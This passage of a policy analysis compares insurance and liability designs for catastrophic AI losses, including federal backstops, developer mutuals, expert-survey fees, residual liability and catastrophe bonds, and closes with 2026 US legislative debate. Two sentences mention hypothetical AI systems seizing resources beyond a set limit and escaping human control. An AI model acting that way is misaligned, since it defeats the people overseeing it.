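An AI backstop would also need a different trigger. The country's nuclear reactors are at known sites, and one agency regulates them all, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures of a foundation model count, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies the event. The law would also set how much developers, the businesses that use their models, and insurers must each bear before the government pays.

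Trout and colleagues would put more private money beneath the government's layer of coverage. They suggest that frontier AI developers insure each other through a mutual, as nuclear reactor owners did for their plants. The members would also have a reason to agree on good practices. Ordinary insurers would contribute expertise but only a small part of the money. The government could help insurers set prices by giving them summary scores from its classified tests of AI models.

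Developers might not form a mutual voluntarily. Trout argued in 2025 that a law requiring developers to buy insurance would prompt the industry to set up either a mutual or a joint underwriting association, in which insurers jointly write policies for risks that are hard to insure.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance, but its pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, leaving the government to reinsure the rare extremes. This seems a poor use of a pool, because private insurers can probably cover recurring losses already. The gap in coverage is above the limits of private policies, where a nuclear-style pool would pay.

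Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a government-backed scheme similar to nuclear insurance, with its own pricing model and oversight. It would apply to uses of AI such as medical risk tools and driverless cars, as well as the most advanced models. Government cover could help where losses from these uses are too unpredictable for insurers to price. But insurers handle losses such as car crashes well, so a broad scheme could replace cover that businesses can already buy.

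### Fees based on what experts expect

Any of these schemes must set a price for covering a disaster that has never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes basing that price partly on a yearly survey. The government would indemnify every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing, and those developers would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and the survey would estimate how likely they are. If the survey put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a planned model at 0.1%, a fair fee would be $100 million, rising to $1 billion if the chance were 1%.

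The survey would include developers, who know the most about their models but would gain from a low estimate. Trout would therefore reward respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores high if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

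| Answer | Share who gave it | Share that people predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 15% | 1.00 |
| No | 70% | 85% | −0.28 |

The score is the base-2 logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. "Yes" was twice as common as people predicted, so it scores 1, although most experts disagreed with it. (The full method also rewards people for predicting the others' answers accurately.)

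This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks the model is dangerous will expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect an honest "yes" to score well. The method is attractive for a risk that nobody can check because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

The method works only if participants expect most others to answer honestly, so Trout wants independent experts to heavily outnumber developers. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk together, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, since an honest answer would raise only its rivals' fees. They might also be tempted to exaggerate the danger of a rival's model. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

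Even when experts answer a survey honestly, the result can be wrong because they share the same mistake. This may have happened with the 1970s government report on reactor accidents. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

Another weakness of the proposed fee is that it may not reward careful developers. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods. If the survey covered only models of a given size, careful and careless developers would pay the same. It would have to cover each developer's precautions, which outside experts would need to know about.

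Even so, a fee has an advantage over Weil's idea of extra court damages for near misses, because a developer knows the fee before it trains the model but can only guess what a court might award. Trout also suspects that some companies would rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

Trout would use some of the fees to support safety research, through a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions, measured here in millions of dollars. If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots add up to four, so the project gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, but the government would have to know who was really paying, because a developer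 that secretly split its $4 million equally among four front companies would also collect the extra $12 million.

The indemnity would be worthless in a catastrophe that also destroyed the government, but the fee could still help by making dangerous training runs expensive. Trout also describes the scheme as a tax on risk, and wants it to expire or shift responsibility to private companies as they become able to take it on.

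### Making rival developers pay

When a US insurance company fails, other insurers in the state usually have to help pay its customers' claims. Friedman (2025) proposes applying the same idea to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would owe the rest.

Each company's share would depend on its risk, calculated by a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman compares this to how US banks pay for deposit insurance. But the formula's inputs mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. The formula would encourage care only if it also counted precautions.

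The strictest version makes the responsible developer pay until it has nothing left. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous foreign buyer take its staff and technology. The law could instead set a fixed amount at which rival developers start paying, or let an official decide. It could also make the responsible company repay its rivals over time, to discourage carelessness. An exception for valuable companies would be easy to abuse because every developer would claim to be close to a breakthrough.

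Under the strict version, the responsible company's owners lose everything whether or not its rivals pay the remaining claims, so the scheme does little to change that company's incentives directly. It works by giving the rivals a reason to watch the company. If one developer had a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm and could pay only $40 billion, its rivals would expect to lose $300 million a year between them. Persuading the developer to halve the risk would save them an expected $150 million a year.

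Friedman suggests that rival developers use agreements on safety practices, outside audits and shared safety technology, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. Developers could also set up a mutual insurer that gives basic cover to companies meeting a minimum standard and more cover to those that do better. All of this depends on courts holding developers liable, because rivals have little to fear if victims seldom win.

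### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds, like those that Pool Re issues, would bring in money from outside the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version in which a separate company would hold investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return for putting it at risk.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the sum at risk each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

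According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 5% of a $100 billion loss. Covering the full loss at the same rates would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion a year. It would also require almost as much money as investors now have in catastrophe bonds and similar products for every kind of disaster, which R Street Institute's *Why a Federal Reinsurer Remains a Bad Idea* puts at $120 billion.

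Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash, so investors would lose money on the bonds and on their other investments at the same time. Some might protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

A bond also needs a precise trigger. An earthquake bond can pay when the ground shakes hard enough, but Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent measure. AI Frontiers discusses triggers based on court awards, technical events (such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit) and total losses across the industry. Courts are accurate but slow. A technical trigger would be faster, but it could pay when no serious harm had occurred or miss a disaster that took another form. AI Frontiers suggests having a technical event set the money aside until a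 court decides who is liable.

The bonds might improve safety if each developer's rate depended on an independent safety index. AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that the risk was higher than they thought. That inference is shaky because investors may also avoid a bond they don't understand. Trout and colleagues similarly doubt that bond prices would reveal much, since outsiders know far less than the developers. Someone would still have to test the models first.

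### A $100 billion loss under three designs

Suppose a widely used AI model fails and costs thousands of businesses $100 billion. There are five frontier developers.

With a backstop on the same terms as the terrorism programme, the businesses' own insurers would pay first. In a $100 billion loss, they might have combined deductibles of $30 billion, or 20% of the $150 billion they earned in eligible premiums the year before. The government would then pay 80% of the remaining $70 billion, or $56 billion. Insurers would pay the other $14 billion, for a total of $44 billion. If their deductibles came to only $10 billion, the government would pay $72 billion.

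Under nuclear-style rules, victims claim against the developer instead. Its liability insurer pays the first $0.5 billion and the five developers share the next $13 billion equally, leaving $86.5 billion.

Under residual liability, the result depends on the developers' assets. Suppose the responsible company can pay $40 billion and the other four can raise $35 billion of the $60 billion they owe.

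| Who pays | Terrorism-style | Nuclear-style | Residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $44 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
| Responsible developer | $0 | $2.6 billion | $40 billion |
| Other developers | $0 | $10.4 billion | $35 billion |
| Government | $56 billion | $86.5 billion, if the law provides a federal layer | $0 |
| Victims | $0 | $86.5 billion, if it doesn't | $25 billion |

The terrorism-style scheme is the surest way to pay the victims if their policies cover AI. Congress would have to require insurers to offer that cover, as it did for terrorism, because the backstop would pay nothing to businesses whose policies exclude AI. The money would come from people who had little control over the model. If the current recoupment rules applied, the Treasury would have to collect about $20.6 billion from commercial policyholders, and taxpayers could be left with the other $35.4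 billion. Insurers might sue the developer to recover what they had paid, but the developer's contracts with business customers often limit its liability to a year's fees.

The nuclear-style layers are small because they suit a different industry. Reactor owners owe about $158 million per reactor, and at that rate five developers would provide only about $0.8 billion. AI companies could afford much more. Trout and colleagues estimate that technology companies spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so $13 billion is about 12 days of that spending. A law could set the industry layer at $50 billion, or $10 billion per developer, and leave about half of the loss for the government.

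Residual liability takes the most money from AI developers, but the amount they would owe is the least predictable. If a start-up with $1 billion caused a $100 billion loss, its four rivals would owe the remaining $99 billion, but they would owe nothing if the responsible company had $100 billion.

### Can a handful of companies share the risk?

The nuclear pool spreads the cost of one accident over 95 reactors. In an AI pool of five developers, each member would bear a large share of every big loss, so joining would protect it much less.

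The members could also fail together. If an attack worked on two developers' models, both would need the pool's help and only three members would be left to provide it. Even a developer whose models were sound could lose customers and investors after a rival's disaster, just when it had to find billions of dollars for the pool. Reactor owners, by contrast, can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, unless regulators close their plants.

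Developers could pay into a fund in advance instead of promising money later. But if each of the five paid $1 billion a year, the fund would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, not counting investment returns.

Pools might work better among the businesses that use AI. Leung and colleagues think insurers owned by their customers could suit industries whose members face similar AI risks. The members would cover their routine losses together and buy reinsurance for larger ones. But if the members all relied on the same model, the reinsurer would still face correlated losses.

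Traditional reinsurers have $805 billion of capital, according to R Street, which opposes a federal reinsurer for home insurance. A $100 billion AI loss would use up about an eighth of that. This suggests that the private sector could survive such a loss, but reinsurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and every other risk they have accepted. They would be reluctant to commit an eighth of it to one event whose probability they can't estimate.

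### Rich companies and newcomers

The biggest AI developers can pay for many of their own mistakes. A backstop that starts at $0.5 billion would protect a company worth hundreds of billions from losses it could easily bear, while its owners kept the profits. Some insurers that specialise in AI estimate the biggest companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, so a company would gain a great deal if taxpayers covered the upper part of its liabilities. The government could avoid most of this subsidy by paying victims only after the developer had exhausted its assets, or by recovering the money from the developer later.

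Compulsory cover could be too expensive for small developers. A $100 million fee would be a minor expense for the largest companies but could stop a start-up from training a model. Charging the start-up the same fee is reasonable if its model is as dangerous as theirs. Trout's scheme exempts models trained with little computing power, which protects newcomers whose models are likely to be less dangerous.

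It would be more worrying if established companies could decide who may compete with them. If the law required every frontier developer to join the industry's mutual, the members would have good reason to keep out reckless companies, whose accidents they would have to pay for, but they would also profit from keeping out careful ones. Residual liability creates a similar temptation, especially if the law lets developers make agreements that antitrust rules would otherwise forbid. A regulator could reduce the danger by approving the membership rules and hearing appeals from rejected companies.

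American businesses use Chinese models that anyone can download, but the companies that made them might refuse to contribute to a US pool. American developers would then have higher costs than their Chinese rivals. If the pool also covered losses from Chinese models, American developers would be paying for their rivals' accidents as well.

### A yearly disaster exercise

The government could start estimating the size of an AI catastrophe without deciding who should pay for it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a yearly exercise for insurers, modelled on the one the Treasury runs for terrorism. Officials would describe in detail an AI disaster, such as a financial collapse or an attack on infrastructure, and insurers would work out what they would owe under existing policies.

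In the terrorism exercise, a contractor combines the insurers' answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. Since 2017, insurers have had to take part unless they have less than $10 million of eligible premiums. More than 700 companies took part that year, by one estimate, compared with 57 in a 2023 round of exercises at Lloyd's of London. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants released radioactive material and caused total losses of over $240 billion. The entire terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI exercise would probably be cheap.

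Carpenter and colleagues argue that even rough estimates are useful, because people who think through a disaster may notice ways to prevent it. RAND has run exercises in which players respond to an AI system that escapes human control, but these do not produce regular estimates of the financial losses. Trout and colleagues also want the Treasury to commission AI scenarios as part of the terrorism exercise.

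The estimates may fall far short of the actual harm, because insurers know only what their policies would pay. If more insurers excluded AI, the estimated losses would fall even though the danger had not changed. An AI version of the 2026 terrorism exercise should also include liability claims, which that exercise left out, and a separate estimate of the losses that no policy covers.

The exercise could estimate what a disaster would cost, but it also would not show how likely one is. Trout's expert survey could provide an imperfect estimate of that likelihood. Officials could run both for several years before Congress decided whether to charge anyone a fee.

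### Backstops and liability shields in Washington

Some people in the insurance and AI industries have called for a federal liability backstop, Hindustan Times reports, but Congress does not appear to have received a bill to create one by early December 2026. Leung and colleagues think a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme is the best way to find enough money for the worst losses, but that it has the weakest short-term political prospects of the options they compare, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

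Politicians have paid more attention to whether people should be able to sue AI developers. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. The protection would be partial, because general state laws against fraud and harm to consumers would still apply.

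By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was arguing for the opposite approach, telling a House committee that the government should not give AI companies a "blank check on liability" and that holding them responsible is the best safeguard, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the companies were asking for an exemption. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something narrower, a waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. That waiver would not stop accident victims from suing.

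David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested another role for insurers. Under the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, staff would report safety problems internally. Sacks said that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to refuse to cover the company's executives in lawsuits against them personally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but it might also make them prefer that staff not record problems at all.

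Several proposals in Congress would make AI developers more accountable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* said that month that the competing proposals were unlikely to advance soon and that some people in the AI industry also oppose a liability shield.

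House progressives have drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies but had not introduced it by late October. It responds to fears of a financial crash, not an accident, and says Congress should help "all harmed Americans instead", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A backstop could fit that principle if it paid victims and left the developer's owners to bear their losses, but opponents would probably still call it a bailout.

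Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 House members. That is fewer than the 60 senators usually needed to end debate on a bill and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest from both parties in some AI laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

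China's government has gone further in using insurance to promote AI. CSIS reports that in March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines to help companies adopt new technology faster. The guidelines make AI a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of reserves, starting in three regions. CSIS sees this as a competitive challenge to the United States but does not want the country to copy China's state-controlled insurers.

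A US backstop that satisfied Bessent would have to leave developers fully liable and pay victims only what the developers could not. It could still protect the public, and it would keep insurers from covering the worst losses alone. But it would offer developers much less than a liability shield, so they would have little reason to lobby for it.
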